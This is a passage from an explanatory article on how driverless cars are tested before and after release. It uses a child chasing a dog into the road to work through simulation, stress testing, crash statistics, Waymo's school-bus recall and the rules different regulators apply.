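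Simulated delays also need to be realistic, because small delays can change the impact speed considerably. Waymo's simulator does not run in real time, so its software could finish each calculation sooner than it would on the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) reports that Waymo corrects for this by giving each part of the software a delay long enough to cover 95% of that part's running times in real cars.

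The child is probably the hardest part to simulate. A developer can write a script in which the child runs at 3 m/s whatever the car does, but a real child might freeze or turn back. A model trained on recorded traffic can make the child react to the car, but the recordings include very few children chasing dogs, so the model may make the child wait at the kerb. There are presumably even fewer recordings of squirrels reacting to robotaxis.

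Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Risk*, describe the same dilemma for traffic in general. Hand-written rules produce only what their designer imagined, while models trained on recordings tend to reproduce common behavior. The researchers use one network to generate plausible movements and a language model to adjust how dangerous the scene should be. However, the network represents only vehicles, so it could not generate the chase.

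### Generative world models

A generative world model is a neural network that produces the next moment of sensor data from the previous moments and the car's actions. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change a scene by typing a description, rearranging the road and the people on it, or making the car drive differently.

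Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, so a scene with the squirrel, the dog and the child should be easy to request. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded, so another driver's video of a real chase could be used as a test.

World models also ease one of the problems with log replay. Some simulators rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions, but their images degrade when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded the view from there. A world model generates the missing parts of the image.

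The details the network fills in only have to look plausible, so they may be wrong. If a squirrel should return two lidar points at 30 m and the network generates ten, the test makes the squirrel too easy to detect. Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of how closely generated sensor data match real data. Movement may be wrong too, since a network trained on a great many videos of dogs may still not generate a realistic reaction when a car brakes in front of one.

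### Test tracks

Testing on a track involves real brakes, tyres, sensors and computing delays. Waymo's staff act out dangerous situations with real vehicles and people where that is safe, and use mannequins where it isn't. They rehearse with only one participant moving at a time, and mark off the area the others must keep out of. Their scenes have included a person breaking away from a crowd and another jumping from the back of a double-parked truck.

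Most of the track testing supplies data for simulation. Engineers change people's positions or speeds in the recorded sensor data, which can turn a safe rehearsal into a near-collision. For instance, an adult could step out well ahead of the car on the track, and engineers could then edit the data so that the person steps out closer to the car.

Waymo also uses the track to check the simulator. Before starting a driverless service in a new area, it runs about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software that it tested in simulation. The car keeps driving itself even if it is about to hit a soft dummy. According to Kusano and colleagues, the simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track does, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most of the tests. This protects against a simulator that makes the car look safer than it is, but it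 doesn't establish that the simulator is accurate, because a simulator in which the car never braked would also pass.

A dummy has roughly the right shape, but it follows a preset path, so it won't hesitate or turn back for the dog. Its foam and fabric may also reflect lidar and radar differently from skin and fur. Staging the full chase would take three dummies timed to a fraction of a second, so a developer could try only a few versions.

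### The chase as a table of parameters

A developer can try far more versions in simulation, but somebody must first list what can vary. The table is one possible list for the chase.

| Parameter | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed when the squirrel appears | 15, 20, 25 mph | 3 |
| Distance to the gap the animals come from | 15, 25, 35, 45 m | 4 |
| Time between the squirrel and the dog | 0.5, 1, 2, 4 seconds | 4 |
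| Time between the dog and the child | 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 seconds | 6 |
| Dog's speed | 3, 5, 8 m/s | 3 |
| Child's speed | 1.5, 3, 4 m/s | 3 |
| Distance between the parked cars and the car's path | 1, 2, 3 m | 3 |
| Obstruction beside the gap | None, car, van | 3 |
| What the dog does next | Carries on, stops in the lane, turns back | 3 |
| Following traffic | None, car 10 m behind, car 20 m behind, motorcycle 10 m behind | 4 |
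| Road surface | Dry, wet | 2 |

These values make 559,872 tests. If each takes 20 seconds, 1,000 computers could run them all in about three hours. But ten values for each of the seven numerical parameters would make 720 million tests, and the same computers would need five and a half months. Waymo aims to finish its collision avoidance tests within several weeks of choosing a new version of the software.

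The developer also has to decide what triggers the child's appearance. Having the child come out a fixed time after the dog is closer to a real chase, and a car that has slowed down will be further back when the child appears. Having the child always come out when the car is 12 m away removes that extra distance, so it is a harder test of braking.

Testing every value of each parameter in a scenario takes far fewer runs than testing every combination of values. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) describes tests of situations such as a child running out between vehicles. The tests varied five parameters with five to nine values each, which makes 15,120 combinations. The paper reports 100% coverage after more than 1,000 runs, because every value appeared at least once. Nine well-chosen runs would also have scored 100%, and 1,000 runs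 can include at most about 7% of the combinations. The paper separately reports that the tests covered 87% of the combinations the researchers considered critical.

Tests also miss scenarios outside their chosen ranges. In that study, pedestrians moved at no more than 2.5 m/s and started at least 10 m from the car, so even 100% coverage would leave out a child running at 3 m/s or one who comes out 8 m ahead.

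### Searching for failures

A search program uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. This works much better if each test records how close the car came to failing, not just whether it passed. The table adds the spare distance for the four tests the car passed in the covering-array example.

| Time between the dog and the child | Spare distance |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.1 m |
| 2 seconds | 4.3 m |
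| 3 seconds | 3.4 m |
| 4 seconds | 0.5 m |

The spare distance falls by 2.9 m between three and four seconds. At that rate, it would reach zero at about 4.2 seconds. The program might therefore try 4.5 seconds next, and the car would hit the child at about 9 mph.

A program that started at three seconds and only accepted changes that lowered the test result would never find the other group of failures, in which the child comes out less than 0.8 seconds after the dog. Search programs reduce this problem by starting from several points. When there are many parameters, a common method is to keep the tests with the worst results so far, change each one slightly, and run them again. Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, chooses which tests to change using a risk score that combines collisions, near misses, lane departures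 and jerky driving.

The score determines which scenarios the search favors. If it measures only the distance to the child, it does not steer the search toward versions in which a motorcyclist hits the car from behind.

### Adaptive stress testing

The search above chooses the conditions before the chase starts. Adaptive stress testing also chooses what goes wrong as it unfolds, and looks for failures that are reasonably likely. Researchers first used it on software that keeps aircraft from colliding, and later on a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crosswalk. For the chase, it would work like this:

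1. Start the simulation with the car's own software driving.
2. Every tenth of a second, choose a small disturbance, such as the dog turning, the child speeding up or the lidar missing a reading.
3. Let the software respond, then move everybody forward.
4. When the run ends, score it by how likely the disturbances were and how bad the result was.
5. Repeat many times, favoring choices that led to higher scores.

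One way to score a run that ends in a collision is

Σ ln *P*(*x*ₜ) + *λs*

where *P*(*x*ₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at time *t*, *s* is the impact speed, and *λ* is the weight given to severity. A run without a collision gets a large penalty, which is smaller if the car came close to one. This leads the program towards collisions before it has found any.

The weight *λ* sets the trade-off between likely crashes and severe ones. Suppose the program finds three crashes (the numbers are invented).

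| Crash | Probability | Impact speed | Score if *λ* = 0 | Score if *λ* = 0.5 | Score if *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child runs out one second after the dog | 1 in 1,000 | 5 mph | **−6.9** | −4.4 | −1.9 |
| The same, and the software detects the child late | 1 in 100,000 | 15 mph | −11.5 | **−4.0** | 3.5 |
| The dog turns back, the child falls and the sensors miss both | 1 in a billion | 25 mph | −20.7 | −8.2 | **4.3** |

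The ranking of crashes depends on the weight given to severity. A high weight favors freak accidents that may never happen, while a weight of zero favors gentle bumps. If harm grows with the square of the impact speed, the first crash causes about 11 times as much expected harm as the second, so it deserves attention first.

The program will rank the crashes wrongly if the assumed probabilities are wrong. Developers can measure how often a lidar misses a reading, but they have much less data on how often a child chasing a dog suddenly speeds up.

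### Importance sampling and the curse of rarity

Adaptive stress testing finds crashes but does not estimate how often the car would crash overall. A developer could simulate dogs running into the road as they occur in real life and count the crashes, but in nearly all of those simulations no child would appear. Importance sampling makes the dangerous cases more common in the simulation, then counts each crash for less to compensate:

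*P*(crash) ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of simulations and *x*ᵢ is one simulated scenario. *I* is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't, *p* is the scenario's probability on real roads, and *q* is its probability in the simulation.

Suppose a child follows the dog in 1% of a car's encounters with dogs, and the car hits the child in one in ten of those cases, so it crashes in one of every 1,000 encounters. In 1,000 ordinary simulations, the developer would expect one crash, with a 37% chance of seeing none. If the developer puts a child behind half of the dogs instead, 1,000 simulations produce about 50 crashes. Each counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, of a crash, so the estimated rate is still about one in 1,000. This estimate is typically within about 14% of the true rate, and ordinary simulation would need about 53,000 runs to be as precise.

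Importance sampling can't correct a wrong assumption about the real world. If the developer assumes that a child follows 1% of dogs into the road but the real figure is 2%, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, however many simulations the developer runs. Importance sampling also can't account for anything that never appears in the simulation, such as a child who comes out ten seconds after the dog.

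The method becomes unreliable when there are many choices to adjust. A ten-second chase with three participants, each making ten small choices a second, involves 300 choices. Each choice has its own ratio of *p* to *q*, and the method multiplies these ratios together. Even if every ratio is between 0.9 and 1.1, the product can be anywhere from about one 50-trillionth to more than two trillion, so a few simulations can dominate the result.

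*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) is an influential attempt to solve this problem. Feng and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to create dangerous situations for the car under test. Most moments in traffic do not affect whether a crash follows, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. The simulated vehicles learned to behave normally nearly all the time and to do something dangerous only at critical moments, which left few ratios to multiply.

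The researchers claimed that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than waiting for crashes in ordinary simulated traffic. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles. The speed-up applies to estimating the crash rate in simulated traffic, so its usefulness depends on how realistic that traffic is. The trained attackers were vehicles, not children or animals.

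Two members of the team, Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, call the underlying problem the "curse of rarity". Critical moments are so uncommon that almost all driving data contain no information about them, so a network trained on more of the same data improves very slowly. The problem affects the software that drives the car as much as the software that tests it.

### Deciding which crashes count as failures

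A program rewarded for causing crashes may cause some that nobody could avoid. It could have a child jump out 1 m ahead of the car, which would reveal nothing about the software. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called CARS. The method reruns each crash with a model of a careful and competent driver in place of the software, while the other vehicle moves exactly as before. The crash counts against the software only if the modeled driver avoids it.

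The researchers applied the same test to crashes from CARS and three other methods. Their main model of a careful driver comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping.

| Method | Crashes that the careful driver would have avoided | Share of the time the other vehicle moved implausibly |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7% | 36% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21% | 73% |
| SafeSim | 45% | 13% |
| CARS | 89% | 0.04% |

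By this standard, a developer who counted every STRIVE crash as a software failure would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. But the standard is debatable. The share of CARS crashes judged avoidable falls to 80% with a Japanese model of a careful driver and rises to 97% with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Only 74% were avoidable under all three models. At roundabouts, where braking alone often isn't enough, the main model avoided only 57.5% of crashes.

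Xiao and colleagues tested only vehicles, with one attacker at a time, and their careful drivers can only brake. A version for the chase would need rules for how a child or a dog can plausibly move and for when the careful driver takes over. One case is the car in the stopping-distance example that ignored the dog and hit the child at about 13 mph. The careful driver in the table has a delay of 0.8 seconds and slows to 10 mph on seeing a dog.

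| When the careful driver takes over | Result | Verdict on the original crash |
|---|---|---|
| When the child appears | Hits the child at about 20 mph | Unavoidable |
| When the dog appears | Stops in time | Software failure |

The same crash can therefore be unavoidable or the software's fault, depending on a choice that the tester makes.

### Waymo's pass mark

A developer needs a rule for deciding whether the test results are good enough. Requiring no collisions would fail every car, since some collisions are unavoidable. Under an international standard for scenario testing, the developer can instead limit how often the car behaves dangerously, or require it to avoid any crash that a careful and competent driver would avoid.

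Waymo's collision avoidance testing covers emergencies that somebody else starts, and compares the car with a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". NIEON represents a sober driver who is always watching the hazard, which no real person manages all the time. Its response time is based on data from real drivers who had their eyes on the road, and is shorter when a hazard develops more suddenly. Waymo uses a stricter response time for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. It also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and gives the model whichever works best, although a real driver would have to choose without knowing which that was.

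To pass, the car must have no more collisions than NIEON and no more crashes likely to cause serious injury. It must meet this standard in each group of similar conflicts, across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. Suppose NIEON crashes in 20 of 100 tests with vehicles and 10 of 100 with pedestrians, while the car crashes in 8 and 15. The car has fewer crashes overall but fails because it did worse with pedestrians.

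However, the same averaging can happen within a group of tests. A car could hit the child in every version of the chase and still pass if it did well enough in other tests where pedestrians come out from behind parked vehicles. Kusano and colleagues argue that beating the model in every variation is impractical, partly because the model's manoeuvre is chosen as the best one in hindsight.

Waymo is stricter about children when it counts serious injuries. It counts a crash with an adult pedestrian if the predicted chance of serious injury is at least 10%, but a crash with a child if the chance is at least 1.5%. Children are more likely to be hit by the lower part of the car, and the injury data Waymo used did not separate pedestrians by age.

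The test leaves out most of what makes a cascade dangerous. It does not estimate the risk of a second conflict caused by the car's own braking or swerving, because that would require predicting how everyone nearby would respond. If a car braked hard for the squirrel and a motorcyclist then hit it, the test would not count the collision against the car. Each pedestrian example that Kusano and colleagues describe also involves only one surprising move, such as a scooter rider suddenly leaving a crosswalk.

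Waymo (2022) reported that its system performed at least as well as NIEON, both for collisions in general and for those that could cause serious injury. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed results from simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes, in which Waymo's software or NIEON replaced the driver who had to respond.

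| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

In every conflict, Waymo's software reduced the injury risk by more than NIEON, the company's model of a human driver, did. That consistency is better evidence of the software's advantage than the number of collisions prevented, which differs by only two. Waymo's staff produced all of these results using the company's simulator and its NIEON model.

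### The speed chosen before the emergency

The Santa Monica collision showed the main objection to NIEON: its simulated driver starts at whatever speed the car was already going. If the car doesn't slow for the dog and hits the child at 13 mph, the NIEON driver, with a careful driver's 0.8-second delay, hits the child at 20 mph, so the car does better. If the car slows to 10 mph for the dog, both stop in time and the result is a tie, so the comparison gives more credit to the car that didn't slow down.

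Waymo also runs what it calls simulated deployments, which use recorded driving to test ordinary situations as well as emergencies. These could reveal a poor choice of speed.

Waymo has since developed a model with Delft University of Technology that could start earlier, called ReD, short for Reference Driver (Waymo, 2026). ReD constantly predicts how the scene will unfold and makes a new plan once enough surprise has built up. Waymo says ReD can also represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts altogether. If so, testers could use it to judge whether the car should have slowed for the dog.

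The published evidence for the research model behind ReD is more limited. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with people in three situations, each with one other vehicle. The researchers tuned the model on a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that drifts across the road, then tested it on a car that turns right without giving way. In that third situation, the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of human drivers'.

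A driverless car could perform as well as a realistic model of a human driver and still crash most of the time in a difficult test. In the hardest version of the oncoming-car test, the model crashed in 82% of runs, and most of the human participants crashed too.

The model also includes an assumption that other drivers will follow the rules until their movements suggest otherwise. When Schumann and colleagues removed that assumption, the model reacted sooner to the turning car and avoided nearly every crash. The equivalent assumption for pedestrians would be that children stay on the pavement, and a careful driver should abandon it as soon as a dog runs out.

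*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier model, from a Waymo-led team, of how drivers adapt when they are uncertain, including when something blocks their view. That is closer to the problem of the hidden child. Waymo has released its research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could extend it to pedestrians. They could then start the model a block before the school in Santa Monica and compare its speed with the Waymo's 17 mph.

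## How much evidence is enough to release a driverless car

Tests before release can show how a driverless car handles the chases into the road that testers thought to include. A developer can also cite miles driven on real roads, where dogs and children run out unplanned. How much those miles prove depends mostly on how rare the failure is.

### What miles without a failure can prove

If a car fails at random at a rate of *r* failures per mile, its chance of driving *M* miles without one is e^(−*rM*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a developer needs a distance over which a car that bad would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−*rM*) to 0.05 gives

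*M* = −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

So it takes about 3 million clean miles to show that a car fails less than once in a million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it did better than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

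Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and at its current pace it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. However, the 275 million-mile requirement applies only if there have been no fatal crashes, whoever is at fault, and each fatal crash raises the distance needed. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

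| Fatal crashes along the way (one death in each) | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| None | 275 million |
| One | 435 million |
| Two | 578 million |

The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a robotaxi, because it covers rural roads, freeways, motorcycles and heavy trucks. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes.

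Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total for four metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles. The same areas account for about 263 million miles of the June total, so Waymo added about 92 million in six months. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take nearly 50 years.

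### Crash rates against human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the existing mileage says a lot more about them.

| Source | Driverless miles | What it counted | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 93% fewer |
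| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report to the police | 68% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes with an injury | 81% fewer |

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA, and compares them with police records from the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to human drivers' crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the figure for human drivers' injury crashes because, by federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It doesn't adjust the figure for serious injuries, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse in that comparison than it should.

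The independent study by Teoh and colleagues is the better check, and its figure for injury crashes almost matches Waymo's. Its results for all police-reportable crashes vary a lot by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin, where the sample was small. The comparison is based on only 64 driverless crashes, and it depends on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions because no other company publishes its driverless miles.

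Written crash descriptions can leave out a lot. Jang found that in at least 18% of crashes in which an airbag went off, the company did not mention the airbag in its written description but recorded it in another field of the same report.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison. About half of driverless crashes involve a car with nobody in it, which leaves fewer people to be hurt, although a child in the road faces the same danger either way. Jang calculated that the empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures somebody. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes setting off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

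The human benchmark includes old cars and people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly corrected for the age of the cars in a study that compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of human drivers in recent models. Waymo still had 90% fewer bodily injury claims. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because there are no records of how many miles people drive in that state.

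### A good average and one rare sequence

Of these results, the one for pedestrians is closest to the case of the squirrel, the dog and the child. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. Seven is a small number that chance could have affected, but the reduction is probably still at least 85%. The seven should include the crash involving the nine-year-old in Santa Monica.

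Yet this is almost no evidence of how the car would handle the chase. Suppose one version of the chase happens once in 100 million miles, and the car hits the child every time. That would cause two or three crashes over 271.3 million miles. Three of the seven crashes could be of this kind, and Waymo would still have 93% fewer than human drivers.

The fleet may also never have met that version. The chance of never meeting it in *M* miles is e^(−*M*/100 million).

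| Miles driven | Chance of never meeting the chase |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 99% |
| 50 million | 61% |
| 100 million | 37% |
| 271.3 million | 7% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 22,000 |

A 7% chance matters because there are many rare sequences. If there were 1,000 of them, each occurring once in 100 million miles, Waymo's fleet would still not have met about 66. It would encounter one of those 66 about every 1.5 million miles, or roughly twice a week at its 2026 pace.

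Handling the chase once doesn't prove much either. To be 95% confident that the car handles at least nine in ten such chases, a developer needs 29 successes in a row. At one chase per 100 million miles, that would take about 2.9 billion miles.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer can't list the situations its cars have never met, but it can estimate how often they will come up. The usual method is Good-Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a fleet has recorded *n* unusual events, and *n*₁ kinds of event have appeared exactly once, then the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about

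*n*₁/*n*

We can see why by treating each event in turn as if it came last. It would be new only if no other event on the list were of its kind, so the share of "new" events is the share whose kind appears only once.

Suppose a fleet records 200 unusual events in 10 million miles (the numbers are invented).

| Times a kind of event appeared | Number of kinds | Number of events |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
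| Twice | 5 | 10 |
| Three times | 4 | 12 |
| More than three times | 9 | 166 |

The chance that the next event is of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. Since the fleet meets an unusual event every 50,000 miles, it should meet a new kind about once every 830,000 miles. In Koopman's arithmetic, the same estimate would be close to zero for the car with 100 kinds of surprise and about 99% for the car with 100,000. Both estimates are nearly right, and the developer doesn't need to know the number of kinds beforehand.

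One encounter with a situation is weak evidence that the car can handle it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that a system has met too few times to handle reliably. In the example, an estimated 17% of future events, or (12 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 4)/200, will be of kinds that the fleet has seen fewer than three times.

The estimate depends on how engineers sort the events. If they file every chase under "animal in road", a dog followed by a child will never count as new. If they record the exact distances, speeds and weather, no two events will match and the estimate will be 100%. This is a serious weakness for hazard sequences, because engineers have to decide which details of a chase matter before they start counting. The estimate also doesn't measure how much harm a new kind of event would do.

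Good-Turing estimation assumes that the next miles will resemble the last ones, so it fails when a company moves to new roads. For example, a count of surprises in Phoenix would be a poor guide to a winter in Minneapolis. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped.

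New software can be as big a change as a new city, since the new version may fail in a situation that the old one handled. Waymo's crash statistics pool every version it has run without a driver, mainly because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. The statistics describe the company's overall record well but are weaker evidence about its latest version.

### The safety case

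Test miles alone can't show before release whether a driverless car is safe enough, so developers also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo says its safety case has to establish an "absence of unreasonable risk", and that it uses crash statistics only as a check afterwards.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists hazards and weaknesses that the developer has to address or justify leaving out, but it sets no pass mark or minimum mileage. It calls for an assessor who is independent of the developer. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims, so that the company finds out after release if a claim is false.

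A short argument for the squirrel, the dog and the child might make these claims:

1. The car detects a dog that runs out ahead of it.
2. It slows to about 10 mph and stays slow until it has passed the gap that the dog came from.
3. From that speed, it can stop for a child who comes out of the gap, unless the child is very close.
4. Once stopped, it stays still while anybody may be beside or under it.
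5. Chases in which any of this fails are rare enough for the residual risk to be acceptable.

A developer can test the first four with recordings, simulation and dummies on a track. The fifth is the weakest because it depends on how often a child appears too soon after the dog or too close to the car, and hardly anybody has recorded enough chases to estimate this.

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) finds much the same weakness in safety arguments generally. Performance measures can support an argument about known and ordinary conditions, but accounting for how one triggering condition depends on another remains a challenge. In a safety argument about a chase, that dependence is the most important thing to account for correctly.

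Developers also differ over what to do when evidence is missing. Kodiak, which builds driverless trucks, says its method counts missing evidence against release, which pushes its engineers towards situations they have barely explored. That seems the right default, although the description is the company's own. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if surprises have a heavy tail, with many kinds that are each very rare, finding enough of them before release may never be practical. Monitoring after release then becomes part of the argument for releasing the car.

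Monitoring works best on events that are common enough to count, such as dogs running into the road, rather than children chasing them. If a fleet driving 3.5 million miles a week meets a dog every 10,000 miles, it meets 350 dogs a week. A developer who has claimed that the car slows for 99% of them should expect it to fail to slow for three or four. If it fails 30 times, the developer learns within a week that the claim is false, probably before a child has been hurt.

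### The school-bus recall

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a good test of this kind of monitoring because the hazard is common, the rule is explicit, and the company knew about the problem early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle, and it had not caused this problem before. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. A car waiting for a school bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

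Two sensible rules, to stop for the bus and to keep out of its way, conflicted only after engineers changed another part of the software. Tests of either rule alone could easily have missed the conflict, and so could a road trial. Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, and the police issued 12 citations over roughly nine weeks, or one every 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a million-mile trial of the new release would have had about an even chance of producing no citations.

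Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report, reasoning that the fleet had driven so many miles that there had probably been other such incidents. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. They finished eight weeks after the first known case, which is fairly quick, and Waymo knew of no collisions.

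The fix did not end the violations. Austin's school district had documented 19, and complained that five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of the cars in those five incidents may not have had the new software yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In an email from NHTSA, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo recalled the software in December, and by then believed that its cars were better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

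The district's attempt to help train the cars, which Koopman has cited, also failed. More examples would help a car that doesn't recognise a bus, but they may do little for one that recognises the bus, stops, and then determines that it can go.

Most of the violations behind NHTSA's November 2026 query came after Waymo said it had updated every car, so they are much stronger evidence against the fix than the five early cases in Austin. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB is also investigating.

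Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Its cars have probably driven more than 80 million miles since then, excluding the summer holidays. At the 2025 rate, that distance would have brought over 50 citations. If the company is right, something has improved a great deal. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it, so the cars could still be passing some buses.

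### What authorities require before release

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve a driverless car's software before a company releases it. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but include no general test of driving ability. NHTSA acts after release, through investigations and recalls. The federal rule closest to the case of the child in the chase is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking. Its tests include a child dummy that runs out from behind parked cars, and as issued it gave manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

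California requires a permit to deploy driverless cars. To get one, a company must define the cars' operational design domain and certify to the Department of Motor Vehicles that it has tested them and is satisfied that they are safe. In 2025 the department proposed also requiring a safety case and at least 50,000 test miles at each permit stage. By the zero-failure formula, 50,000 miles without a failure show only that a car fails less than once in about 17,000 miles, so nearly all the evidence about rare scenarios would have to come from the safety case.

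The European Union goes further by requiring a government authority to approve the system, under Regulation 2022/1426, in force since 2022. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, checks its simulations and runs its own tests, and the manufacturer has to report on safety after release. The regulation also suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of driving. At an average of 25 mph, a manufacturer would need 750 million miles without a death to demonstrate that, so it has to rely mostly on other evidence. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough* favours measuring residual risk per hour because the public and the authorities can understand it.

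The United Nations sets vehicle rules that many countries adopt. Its regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, applies only to roads where pedestrians are prohibited, so it doesn't cover the chase. A UN working group has drafted a much broader regulation on automated driving that combines a safety case with audits, track tests, road tests and monitoring. The final vote was planned for June 2026, so the regulation would come into force in early 2027 at the earliest.

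Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has the most demanding wording. It requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. The government planned to have the full approval system working in the second half of 2027 and to allow limited passenger pilots before then.

China has relied on staged trials. Under national rules from 2021, a company tests on a closed track and then on public roads. It can start carrying passengers on a trial basis, with a safety driver, after 240 hours or 1,000 km (620 miles) of testing in the same area without causing a crash. Cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen have their own rules for later stages. Driving 620 miles without causing a crash shows that the car basically works, but provides no evidence of how it handles rare events.

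None of these authorities requires a company to test how its car handles a dog followed by a child. The more important difference is that an outside authority in the EU judges the company's argument that it has covered such sequences, while nobody at the federal level in the United States does so until something goes wrong.

### The dispute over cars that are safer on average

Waymo argues for releasing cars that still make mistakes because waiting would lead to more deaths. It cites a RAND study that modelled releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers against waiting years for much safer ones, and found that the earlier release generally prevented more harm. By Waymo's figures, its cars have had about three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. If Waymo had held its cars back until they never passed a stopped school bus, most of the other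 55 crashes would have happened.

Some critics accept the safety statistics but argue that beating human drivers is too low a standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but "still an unlivable standard". That criticism is fair, but it's a weak reason to prefer human drivers, who fall even further short of an acceptable level of safety.

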